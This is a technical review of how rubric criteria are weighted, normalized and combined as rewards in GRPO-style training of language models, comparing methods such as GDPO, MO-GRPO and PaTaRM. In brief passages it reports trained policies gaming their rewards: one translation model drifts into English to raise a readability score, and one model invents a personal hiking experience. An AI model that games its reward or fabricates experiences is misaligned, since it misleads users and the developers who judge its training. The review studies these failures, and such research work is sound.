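An average gain of 5.2 points from about 5,000 training examples is impressive, though more than a third of it comes from Judgemark, which tests judging rather than writing. DeepSeek-V3 still did slightly better on all three tests of instruction-following. Outside these tests, general knowledge and social reasoning held up, and the score on the 2024 AIME math competition rose by 4.2 points. But scores fell by 4.3 points on programming and 2.7 on hard science questions, so the claim that reasoning ability was preserved is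 true mainly of the average.

The staged policy lost much less on IFEval than the one trained only on creativity, and it gained on Collie, so a model can keep its ability to follow instructions through creative training. Whether the order matters is still unclear from these results, because Huang and colleagues don't report scores for a policy trained on the same tasks together.

One of their examples also illustrates the limits of a veto. A user asks, "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The original model replies that it has no such experiences and offers to help the user reflect. Rubicon describes a solo trek through the Swiss Alps that never happened. The style rubric asked for authenticity and plain language but not for honesty, so neither the weights nor the veto discouraged the invention. (The answer isn't very plain either, with its "symphony of ache".)

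### Matching the rule to the criterion

None of these studies compares all the rules on the same rubric, judge and policy. The evidence for each is therefore uneven.

| Kind of criterion | Suitable rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities that can make up for each other, such as detail and style | Weighted sum, adjusted for overlap | Measured: adjusted weights beat equal ones in training two policies |
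| Qualities whose importance varies by request | Weights predicted from the prompt | Partly measured: ArmoRM judged answers well, but without a comparison with fixed weights |
| Qualities that an answer needs together, such as helpfulness and harmlessness | Log-sigmoid sum or geometric mean | Log-sigmoid sum measured with two small reward models; geometric mean supported by argument |
| Qualities that only need to reach a certain level, such as clarity | Threshold on the average | Measured with GPT-2 and two rewards |
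| Faults that nothing can excuse, such as dangerous advice | Gate | Mixed: Rubicon's developers report steadier training without figures |
| Criteria that matter only if another is met | Credit that depends on the first criterion | Argument only |

The evidence for gates is the weakest. Failure clauses made little difference to policies trained on medical rubrics, and Ding used minimum scores to select training examples, not to change the reward. A gate is still sensible when a fault is serious and easy to detect. If the judge often makes mistakes about the fault, a smaller penalty is safer.

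A developer could also combine these rules. For the mold question, they could average the criteria within each dimension, so that paraphrased criteria don't give it extra weight, and then take the geometric mean of the dimensions. A separate gate could cancel the entire reward only if the answer recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which could poison the user. An answer that doesn't mention gloves would lose only part of its reward.

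## Using combined rewards to update the model

GRPO turns the combined rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and both steps discard information. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that the optimizer receives only one number per answer rather than a separate signal for each criterion, so a distinction lost from that number can't influence the policy.

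### Criteria that cancel

Suppose the reward is a weighted average, c_ij is answer i's score on criterion j, and the weights w_j sum to 1. Subtracting the group's average reward gives

$$R_i-\bar R=\sum_j w_j\,(c_{ij}-\bar c_j)$$

where the bars mark group averages. If every answer has the same score on a criterion, its bracket is zero and the criterion drops out, whatever its weight. It doesn't affect the standard deviation either. A safety warning could be worth half the points in a medical rubric and still have no effect on an update in which all 16 answers omit it. If the answers differ only in tone, tone decides the whole update, and dividing by the standard deviation brings that update up to full strength.

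*CompoWorld* (2026), which trains agents, gives more weight to criteria that fewer answers meet. This helps if at least one answer in the group meets the criterion, because training can then reinforce that answer. Answers can also tie because they all succeed. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that when all the answers in a group had the same rubric score, it was almost always because they met every criterion.

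Other combination rules treat a shared score differently. If every answer scores 0.2 for citing sources and higher on everything else, taking the minimum gives them all a reward of 0.2 and hides their other differences. With a geometric mean, a shared score above zero multiplies every reward by the same factor, and the division then removes that factor.

### Different totals, same advantages

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe another loss, which occurs even when the answers differ. In a group of two, as in the debugging example, the size of the gap between the rewards doesn't affect the advantages. With two yes-or-no criteria worth one point each, totals of 0 and 1 therefore give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, namely −0.71 and 0.71. (They aren't −1 and 1 because the researchers divide by one less than the number of answers when they calculate the standard deviation.)

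The better answer still wins, but an answer that beats its rival on both criteria has no more influence than one that wins on a single criterion. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward before adding them:

$$A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

Here r_{k,i} is answer i's score on reward k, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the answers to one prompt. A second step subtracts A's mean over the batch of prompts and divides by A's standard deviation over the batch, so that the advantages don't grow as developers add rewards. The table shows the advantages before this second step, with equal weights.

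| Criteria met by the two answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| None and one | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| None and both | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| One and both | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| One each, but different ones | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO therefore restores the difference in strength but does not break the tie in the last row. It also does not separate three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it can. The normalized scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add up to zero for each answer.

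### What GDPO improved

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, math and programming. For tool calling, one reward scored the correctness of calls from −3 to 3, and another scored their format as 0 or 1. For math, a correct answer earned one point, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned another. The table gives some of the results, with the tool-calling figures averaged over five runs.

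| Model and measure (%) | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool-calling accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME answers over the limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME answers over the limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

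Neither GRPO nor GDPO improved the models' accuracy on AIME, but GDPO shortened the answers with less loss of accuracy than GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not work. In the tool-calling test, that version never produced the right format.

The math experiments also show that changing a reward's weight can fail to change its priority in training. Models trained with both methods learned to keep answers short within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, because short answers were much easier to learn than correct ones.

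Giving the length point only to correct answers worked better. With this rule, GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit. GRPO with the same rule reached 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers exceeded the limit. This is good evidence for making credit on an easy criterion depend on a harder one, at least when programs can check both.

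An independent comparison was less favorable to GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of a Qwen coding model with seven rewards, including rewards for valid syntax, passing every test and running fast. GDPO's average score over four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest, which has 7 billion parameters.

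Their own method keeps GRPO's total reward and changes only the divisor, calculated from the correlations between the rewards. It beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. Every answer in a group has the same divisor, so the change affects only how strongly each prompt counts, not which answers GRPO favors. With these reward weights, the advantages are also usually less than a third the size of GRPO's, so smaller updates may explain some of the gain. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) found that the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can change which of two prompt-selection methods appears better.

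### When one reward drowns out another

The other reason to normalize rewards separately is that their scores may vary by very different amounts. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between reward k and GRPO's advantage is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_k,A)=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_K^2}}$$

where σ_k is the standard deviation of reward k. If one reward has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy will learn almost entirely from the second, even if the developer gave both the same weight. MO-GRPO uses the same formula as GDPO's first step, with equal weights, and raises the smaller correlation to 0.71 while lowering the larger one to 0.71.

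Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English to Japanese. One reward measured closeness to a reference translation and the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read. With GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it answered in English. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the GRPO-trained model's answers beat the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with MO-GRPO.

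The same thing happened in Chinese. After GRPO training, 68.7% of the model's translations were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO training. The researchers then repaired the faulty reward by adding a large penalty for answers in the wrong language, which removed most of the difference between the methods. The share of translations in the wrong language fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and their win rates against the original model were 71.5% and 74.0%.

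MO-GRPO can also change the model too little. On general instructions, a reward model that tends to favor long answers conflicted with a reward for matching the reference answer's length, and both scores stayed close to their starting values. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, but it means that training achieved very little.

### The cost of equal influence

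Scores on a criterion may vary little because its scale is narrow, in which case enlarging the differences makes sense. They may also vary little because the answers are nearly equal on that criterion, and then normalization mostly enlarges the judge's errors. Suppose four answers have these scores for accuracy and politeness, and both criteria count equally.

| Answer | Accuracy | Politeness | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before the batch step |
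|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Q | 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| R | 0 | 0.80 | −0.90 | −1.37 |
| S | 0 | 0.84 | −0.83 | 0.63 |

S is wrong, but it scores 0.04 higher for politeness, and separate normalization gives it the largest advantage in the group because of that difference. The batch step doesn't change the order. Halving the weight on politeness would put the correct answers first again, though a developer might not notice that it needed changing.

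Yes-or-no criteria have a milder version of this problem. If one answer in 16 meets a criterion, the standard deviation of its scores is about half as large as when eight answers meet it. GDPO therefore roughly doubles the influence of the rare success. This helps if the answer really meets the criterion but hurts if the judge passed it by mistake.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tested a related correction. They scored each criterion by how much more likely a judge was to reply "yes" than "no", on a logarithmic scale. The gap between answers that met a criterion and answers that didn't was much larger for some criteria than for others, so equal weights did not give equal influence. They then used the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same gap. After rescaling, the share of groups the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3%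 to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

This is partly because dividing by a small gap also enlarges the errors in that criterion's scores. Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores to a range they estimate from each group, so that no single criterion can add too much to the difference between two answers. Among the methods they compared, this gave the best rankings and, when used as a GRPO reward, the best WritingBench score.

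A fixed scale is another compromise. Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's average and spread once, on older translation data, and used those values throughout training. The policy didn't exploit readability, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. In the politeness example, if politeness scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.2, a lead of 0.04 would be a fifth of a standard deviation, and the correct answers would get the higher combined reward. Because the typical spread differs between kinds of text, a developer would need to measure it separately for each task type.

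### Training on some criteria at a time

Training the policy on only one kind of criterion at a time prevents the scores for one kind from outweighing those for another. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this approach ARL-RR in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*. They grouped HealthBench's criteria by its five axes, which include completeness and accuracy. In each pass through the training data, the reward is the weighted average of the scores on one axis, and the next pass uses another axis.

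They trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, tested on the other 1,000, and averaged the results over five runs. The baseline was ordinary GRPO on the weighted average of all the criteria, with the same number of prompts and updates.

| Policy | All criteria together | One axis at a time | Seconds per step, together | Seconds per step, one axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 | 220 | 90 |
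| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 | 260 | 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 | 290 | 140 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 | 340 | 180 |

The gains are small but consistent, and training takes about half the time because the judge reads fewer criteria. Lan and colleagues attribute the gains to reward variance, which averaged 0.10 when they combined all the criteria and 0.16 to 0.20 for single axes. Averaging shrinks the variance, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a smaller variance doesn't by itself produce smaller advantages. Having a clearer task in each stage may explain the gains better.

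The ARL-RR paper does not compare its method with GDPO, on the grounds that methods for a fixed set of rewards can't handle criteria that vary between prompts. But its five axes are a fixed set, so GDPO could normalize each axis separately. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether alternating between axes is better than combining them with a more careful formula.

The order of the axes also mattered. The 4-billion-parameter policy scored 0.712 on average with random orders, and 0.746 with a search that tried each axis on 30% of the data before choosing the next one. The search used each axis three times in 15 stages, so only the order differed. It chose the best-scoring policy at each stage, which can inflate the final score unless the conversations used for choosing are separate from those used for the final test.

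Alternating did not protect the policy from a weak judge. When a 4-billion-parameter model judged the answers in training, the trained policy scored 0.84 with that judge but only 0.66 with a 32-billion-parameter one.

If the reward covers only one axis at a time, the policy can get worse on the others without lowering its reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds a criterion every 100 steps and keeps the earlier ones. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the other half is divided equally among the older ones. With five criteria, the newest has a weight of 0.5 and each of the others has 0.125.

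Their Qwen3-4B policy beat the original model in 73.9% of comparisons on FictionBench, a test of short stories, while a policy trained on a whole rubric at once won 57.5%. On another writing benchmark, they scored 80.9 and 80.3, respectively. The new method also scored answers by comparing them in pairs, while the other policy's judge scored them individually, so the difference can't be attributed to the order of the criteria alone.

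### Which task dominates a mixed batch

When a batch mixes math problems with requests for stories, GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt separately, so it never compares math rewards with story rewards. But the tasks also compete over the direction of the update, because all the prompts change the same parameters. A rough measure of a task's influence is the number of its prompts multiplied by the typical size of their advantages.

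Suppose a batch has 16 math problems and 16 story requests, with 16 answers to each. The policy gets 95% of the math answers right, so the 0-or-1 rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.22. All 16 answers are correct for about 44% of the math problems, so only about nine of the problems contribute to the update. A judge scores the stories from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2.

| How the software scales the rewards | Pull of math | Pull of stories |
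|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average only | 3.5 | 32 |
| The same, with story scores from 0 to 1 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 9 | 16 |
| GDPO with nine uncorrelated story criteria | 9 | 48 |

Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, scoring stories on a scale of 10 instead of 1 would give them ten times as much influence on the update. GDPO introduces a different imbalance, because the sum of nine uncorrelated normalized rewards has a standard deviation of 3, while that of a single math reward is 1. The batch step divides both by the same number, so the ratio stays the same. A developer who uses GDPO on mixed tasks may also need to rescale the sum for each prompt.

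The same division gives chance differences between equally good stories as much weight as real differences between math answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents earned a small extra reward for predictions. The researchers varied this reward's coefficient tenfold, but normalization kept the advantages about the same size, and every run collapsed.

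Normalization is still useful on average. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found that on two sets of math problems, normalization helped most in the middle of training, especially on harder problems. Early in training, noisy updates could hide the benefit, and late in training it stopped growing.

Normalizing within a prompt doesn't change how many prompts of each type are in the batch, so a developer has to choose those shares. Discarding tied groups can shift the shares. If the software replaces each tied group with a random prompt from the whole collection, math falls from half of the example batch to about 36%, because 44% of its groups are tied. Drawing the replacement from the same task type keeps the shares equal. Longer answers also count for more if the software averages over all the tokens in the batch instead of averaging within each answer first. A 4,000-token proof then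 counts 20 times as much as a 200-token poem.

### Mixing tasks or training on them in turn

Tasks can interfere with each other even in a well-balanced batch, which may be why Llama got worse with RLAR's hand-chosen rewards. Training on only one kind of task also has risks, which Rubicon's developers tried to limit by training in stages.

Training a model on one task can lower its performance even on a similar task. When Hu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on LeetCode problems, its score on HumanEval, another programming test, fell from 78.7% to 73.8% with GRPO and to 76.8% with GDPO, but didn't change with their own method. How the software normalizes the rewards may therefore affect what the policy forgets, although this evidence comes from a single benchmark.

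Training on one task after another also has some support. Lan and colleagues cite *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) as evidence that training on tasks in sequence can limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training. DeepSeek mixed tasks in one stage for V3.2 and trained separate specialists for V4.

None of these results isolates the effect of order. That would take two runs with the same prompts, rewards and number of updates, one mixing checkable and rubric-scored tasks throughout and the other training on one type and then the other. The developer would also need to test every task after each stage, because performance on one task can fall without lowering the average.

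Until such results exist, keeping some prompts from earlier tasks in every later stage is a sensible precaution. These prompts have no effect on the update until some answers start to fail, just as a criterion has no effect when every answer meets it.

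## Comparing the schemes

GRPO works the same way whether the reward comes from four fixed dimensions or from a rubric written for one prompt, so an experiment can change only the criteria, though few do. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) come close in *PaTaRM*, where they train a reward model with criteria set in advance for a whole domain, with criteria generated for each case, and with both.

### Set criteria, generated criteria or both

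PaTaRM's preset criteria depend on the domain. Chat has one criterion, which is usefulness. Safety also has one. Math and code are both judged on correctness and logic. Instruction-following is judged on whether the answer covers every requirement and whether it respects every restriction. After reading the prompt and an answer, the model adds one to three criteria of its own, scores the answer on each criterion and gives a total out of 10. It decides how to balance the criteria, without preset weights.

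In one example, a user asks for an easy way to clean a showerhead. One answer explains how to soak it in a bag of vinegar. It scores 9 for usefulness, 8 for simplicity and 7 for safety, with a total of 8.3. A worse answer suggests scrubbing with a brush. For this answer the model also generates a criterion for comprehensiveness, and the total is 4.8. The model therefore judges the two answers by different criteria, which is the usual problem with writing criteria for one answer at a time. The totals also don't follow one formula. The worse answer's total is the plain average of its four scores, but the better answer's three scores average 8.0, not 8.3. The gap between these two answers is too large for this inconsistency to matter, but it could change the order of two good answers in a GRPO group.

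Most preference data records which of two answers is better, not how good each one is. PaTaRM nevertheless learns from such pairs to score single answers. During training it scores each answer several times, separately. If one judgment gives the preferred answer a score of s, and the rejected answer's average score is r̄, that judgment earns

$$R=\begin{cases}1.4 & \text{if } s-\bar r>2\\ 1.2 & \text{if } 0<s-\bar r\le 2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

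A judgment of the rejected answer receives the same rewards if its score is below the preferred answer's average, and a badly formatted judgment receives a penalty of 0.5 or 1. Suppose three judgments give the preferred answer 9, 7 and 5, and three give the rejected answer 4, 6 and 8. The averages are 7 and 6. The preferred answer's scores must be above 6 to earn a reward, so the 9 gets 1.4, the 7 gets 1.2 and the 5 gets nothing. The rejected answer's scores must be below 7, so the 4 gets 1.4, the 6 gets 1.2 and the 8 gets nothing. When Jian and colleagues gave a flat reward of 1.3 for any lead, the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed late in training. The finished model needs only one call per answer, so it doesn't have to compare every pair in a group.

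The table shows the accuracy on RewardBench with each kind of criteria.

| Criteria | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set only | 92.5 | 64.7 | 77.0 | 87.2 | 80.4 |
| Generated only | 88.6 | 70.4 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 81.2 |
| Both | 90.8 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 87.0 | 81.4 |

Combining the two kinds of criteria gains 0.2 points over generated criteria alone, less than the standard deviation of 0.31 that the finished 8-billion-parameter model showed over four runs. The combined version falls between the other two on all four subsets, so it looks more like a compromise than an improvement. Using generated criteria for chat and safety and set criteria for reasoning would average about 82, though that choice benefits from knowing the results. This split makes some sense, because correctness and logic suit nearly every math problem, while the qualities of a good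 chat answer vary more.

These are the highest scores each version reached during training. Jian and colleagues report peaks because the results were unstable. Accuracy peaked early with set criteria alone and declined over training with generated criteria alone. Stability may be a better reason to combine the two than the extra 0.2 points, but peak scores don't measure it.

### Against a reward model without criteria

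Jian and colleagues also trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on the same data.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
| Ordinary reward model, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 81.9 | 73.2 | 64.9 |
| Ordinary reward model, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 | 73.0 |

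The ordinary reward model beat PaTaRM on RewardBench but did clearly worse on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers. On the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, the ordinary model did worse than an untrained judge, probably because it had learned to favor style. PaTaRM's advantage may come from writing out its reasoning before it gives a score, rather than from its criteria. Training a judge on the same pairs to reason without criteria would separate the two explanations.

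For policy training, Jian and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM as the reward in GRPO and compared it with a Skywork reward model. The table gives the average of IFEval's four accuracy measures and the overall InFoBench score.

| Policy | IFEval, before | Skywork | PaTaRM | InFoBench, before | Skywork | PaTaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 40.1 | 46.7 | 49.2 | 66.7 | 78.7 | 84.3 |
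| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.5 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 87.8 | 89.2 |

PaTaRM did better than Skywork for every policy, by 1.1 to 3.3 points on IFEval. On InFoBench, its lead was 0.9 to 1.5 points for three of the policies. Its 5.6-point lead for the base model is unreliable because Skywork's overall score (78.7) is higher than its scores on both the easy part (77.1) and the hard part (73.6), and an average can't be higher than both.

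PaTaRM's training included no instruction-following data, which makes the result more impressive. But its fixed criteria for that domain are whether a response covers every requirement and respects every restriction. These closely match what the two benchmarks measure, and Skywork was not given these criteria. Jian and colleagues didn't train a policy with the ordinary reward model built from the same data, or with only one kind of criteria, so these results can't show which kind helped.

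The controlled experiment by Weng and colleagues gives a fairer comparison with Skywork. Training with Skywork as the reward lowered the policy's IFEval score by 1 point, while training with a rubric for each prompt raised it by 7.6. On WritingBench, the policy trained with Skywork scored 0.8 points higher than the one trained with rubrics. In their checklist study, Viswanathan and colleagues similarly found that Skywork did better in general conversation but worse on following instructions. Explicit criteria seem to help most when the prompt states its requirements, and less when quality is a matter of taste.

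### Criteria written by people and by models

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge the same and changes only who writes the rubric. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a known human preference. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The table gives the accuracy of four of the seven judges.

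| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

All seven judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two random human criteria and 58.0% with a full rubric of its own. More computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled four rubrics and 46.8% when it sampled 32.

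The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that mislead judges, such as those in which the worse answer is much longer, better formatted or more confident. That is why two of the judges in the table did worse than chance without a rubric, and why criteria that exclude style are unusually valuable on these pairs.

The kinds of mistakes probably generalize better than the size of the gap. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. A criterion that the annotators left out isn't necessarily wrong, though Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations. For example, one user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checks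 the arithmetic, so it favors an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks. On safety, judges with generated rubrics were right for only 25% to 39% of pairs, often because the rubric didn't require a refusal. With human rubrics they were right for at least 88%.

Even with good criteria, the best judges were wrong about 15% of the time. In one case, the rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge marked an answer as failing this requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation. A gate would have prevented this mistake, which is a reason not to let the judge weigh essential criteria against others.

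*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compares generated and expert rubrics without deliberately selecting misleading pairs. Its method, which is unrelated to Ant Group's Rubicon, drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria for faults that the rubric misses and removes those that reward weak or evasive answers. The researchers used each rubric to rank answers from eight models and measured how well the ranking matched the one from the experts' rubric. The average rank correlation over four benchmarks was 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the recursive method of Shen and colleagues. A correlation of 1 is not a realistic target, because two experts' rubrics for the same prompt wouldn't agree perfectly either, but at 0.43 the generated and expert rubrics can still disagree considerably about which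 answers are good.

Tkachenko and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and scored it on 500 others with the physicians' criteria. The model trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 20.5% higher than the starting model and 4.5% higher than the model trained with rubrics from the recursive method. They did not train a model with the physicians' own criteria as the reward, although HealthBench supplies them, so the experiment does not measure how much lower a model scores when its training rubrics are written by a model instead of physicians.

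*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with a benchmark's own rubrics to training with generated ones. It changed only the source of the rubric and kept the policy, training algorithm (GRPO) and scoring method the same. Gemini's rubrics gave the best scores on LocalSearch, an agent task, and on GPQA. Rubrics from the third round of a self-improvement procedure gave the best score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. The benchmark's own rubrics were not the best on any of the three. The paper's explanation is that a rubric can match a benchmark's standard exactly and still be too coarse, or cover too little, to train a policy well.

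### One rubric for all prompts or one for each

Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) make the clearest training comparison between general and prompt-level criteria in *ARES*. They turned web documents into about 102,000 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric of about 11 weighted criteria. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on the same questions, using four rewards. One reward used a general rubric, which applied the same criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, to every question.

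| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without criteria | 44.43 | 38.84 | 34.20 | 49.53 |
| One general rubric | 45.97 | 39.19 | 45.66 | 51.79 |
| A rubric for each question | 41.45 | 38.24 | 54.88 | 52.69 |
| Similarity to the reference answer | 50.13 | 37.12 | 10.54 | 46.25 |

The question-specific rubrics lead by 0.9 points on average, but only because of IFEval. Over the other six tests, the general rubric is ahead by 0.5. It scores higher on health and writing, the two open-ended tests, where specific criteria might seem most useful. Even the judge without criteria beats the specific rubrics on both. The general rubric may do well because it rewards completeness, which counts heavily on HealthBench. Li and colleagues present healthcare as one of the largest gains from their rubrics. This is true compared with further pretraining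 on the same documents, but not compared with the general rubric.

*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on a single task type, reviewing scientific papers. Given a paper and a category of weakness, the policy has to identify a specific fault and suggest a fix. GPT-5.4 wrote a rubric for each training example using a human-written reference, its own reference and sample outputs from the policy. Answers that broke a hard rule got a reward of 0, and the rest got a weighted score. The table gives GPT-5.4's ratings of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

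| Reward | Faults: technical accuracy | Faults: overall | Suggestions: actionability | Suggestions: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Task-level rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Judge without a rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Prompt-level rubric | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

The task-level rubric lowered three of the four ratings, plausibly because a rubric shared by all papers can require specific suggestions but can't name the experiment that a particular paper lacks. The prompt-level rubrics had two other advantages. They contained information from reference reviews, which a shared rubric can't include. GPT-5.4 also wrote the rubrics, judged the answers during training and rated the results, so a policy that learned GPT-5.4's preferences would score well whether or not its reviews were better. Ma and colleagues acknowledge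 this risk. Their human raters mostly preferred the final policy to other systems, but did not compare the four rewards.

The two studies also make different comparisons, because the general rubric in *ARES* covers every kind of task, while the shared rubric in *ActReview* covers only one. Neither compares all three levels. In AdaptRubric's ablation, a task-level rubric and prompt-specific checks each improved the judge, but the ablation measured only verdicts on recorded attempts. *AMARIS* (2026) tried different ways of revising rubrics during training, with one shared rubric and with a rubric for each prompt. The methods ranked in broadly the same order in both settings, so lessons about revising rubrics may carry over from one level to the other.

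### The schemes side by side

The table covers the main schemes. "Yes" in the training column means that researchers used the scheme to train a policy, not that it beat the alternatives.

| Scheme | What is classified | Source of the criteria | How scores combine | Tested in training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model (Skywork) | Nothing | Unstated, learned from preferences | One learned score | Yes | Preference data, then one quick pass per answer |
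| Fixed dimensions (UltraFeedback) | Nothing | Researchers | Plain average | Yes, with DPO | One short list to write |
| Fixed dimensions, changing weights (ArmoRM) | Nothing explicitly; weights depend on the prompt | Existing rating datasets | Predicted weights | Yes, with DPO | Ratings and preferences for training |
| Dimensions by task type (SaMer) | One of 36 scenarios, during its own training | Questionnaires and three students | Predicted weights | No | 0.04 seconds per answer |
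| Rules by response type (OpenAI) | The kind of response a request needs | Researchers | Fitted weights, added to a helpfulness score | Yes | 518 labeled answers and a large judge |
| Rubric generated for a task type (AdaRubric) | Nothing; the task description is given | Model | Weighted average, with a minimum for each dimension | Yes, with DPO | One rubric per task type |
| Rubric generated for a prompt (Gunjal and colleagues) | Nothing | Model with a reference answer | Weighted sum or one overall score | Yes | One rubric and reference per prompt |
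| Rubric learned from preferences (Liu and colleagues) | Nothing | Contrast between better and worse answers | Judge's overall verdict | Yes, with DPO | Two 8-billion-parameter models |
| Rubric written by experts (HealthBench, ClinConsensus) | Themes, in HealthBench, for reporting | Physicians | Points earned, or equal weights | Yes, for HealthBench | 10 to 20 hours per case in ClinConsensus |
| Set and generated criteria (Jian and colleagues) | The domain | Researchers and model | Judge's own balance | Yes | 25% to 39% more time per step than an ordinary reward model |
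| Rubric, overall score and programs (Weng and colleagues) | A coarse task label | Model | Weighted average with a changing weight | Yes | As many graphics cards for judging as for training |
| Router (RLAR) | The task, in up to three words | Built into each chosen tool | The chosen tool's score | Yes | 23.7 million GPT-5 tokens and 72 GPU hours per run |

The papers report their costs in different units. Weng and colleagues used 16 high-end graphics cards to train the policy and another 16 to judge its answers. At the low end, *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on a Gemini judge for 50 training steps, using about 320 prompts with about seven criteria each. That figure excludes the time experts had already spent curating the criteria.

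### Why results from different papers are hard to compare

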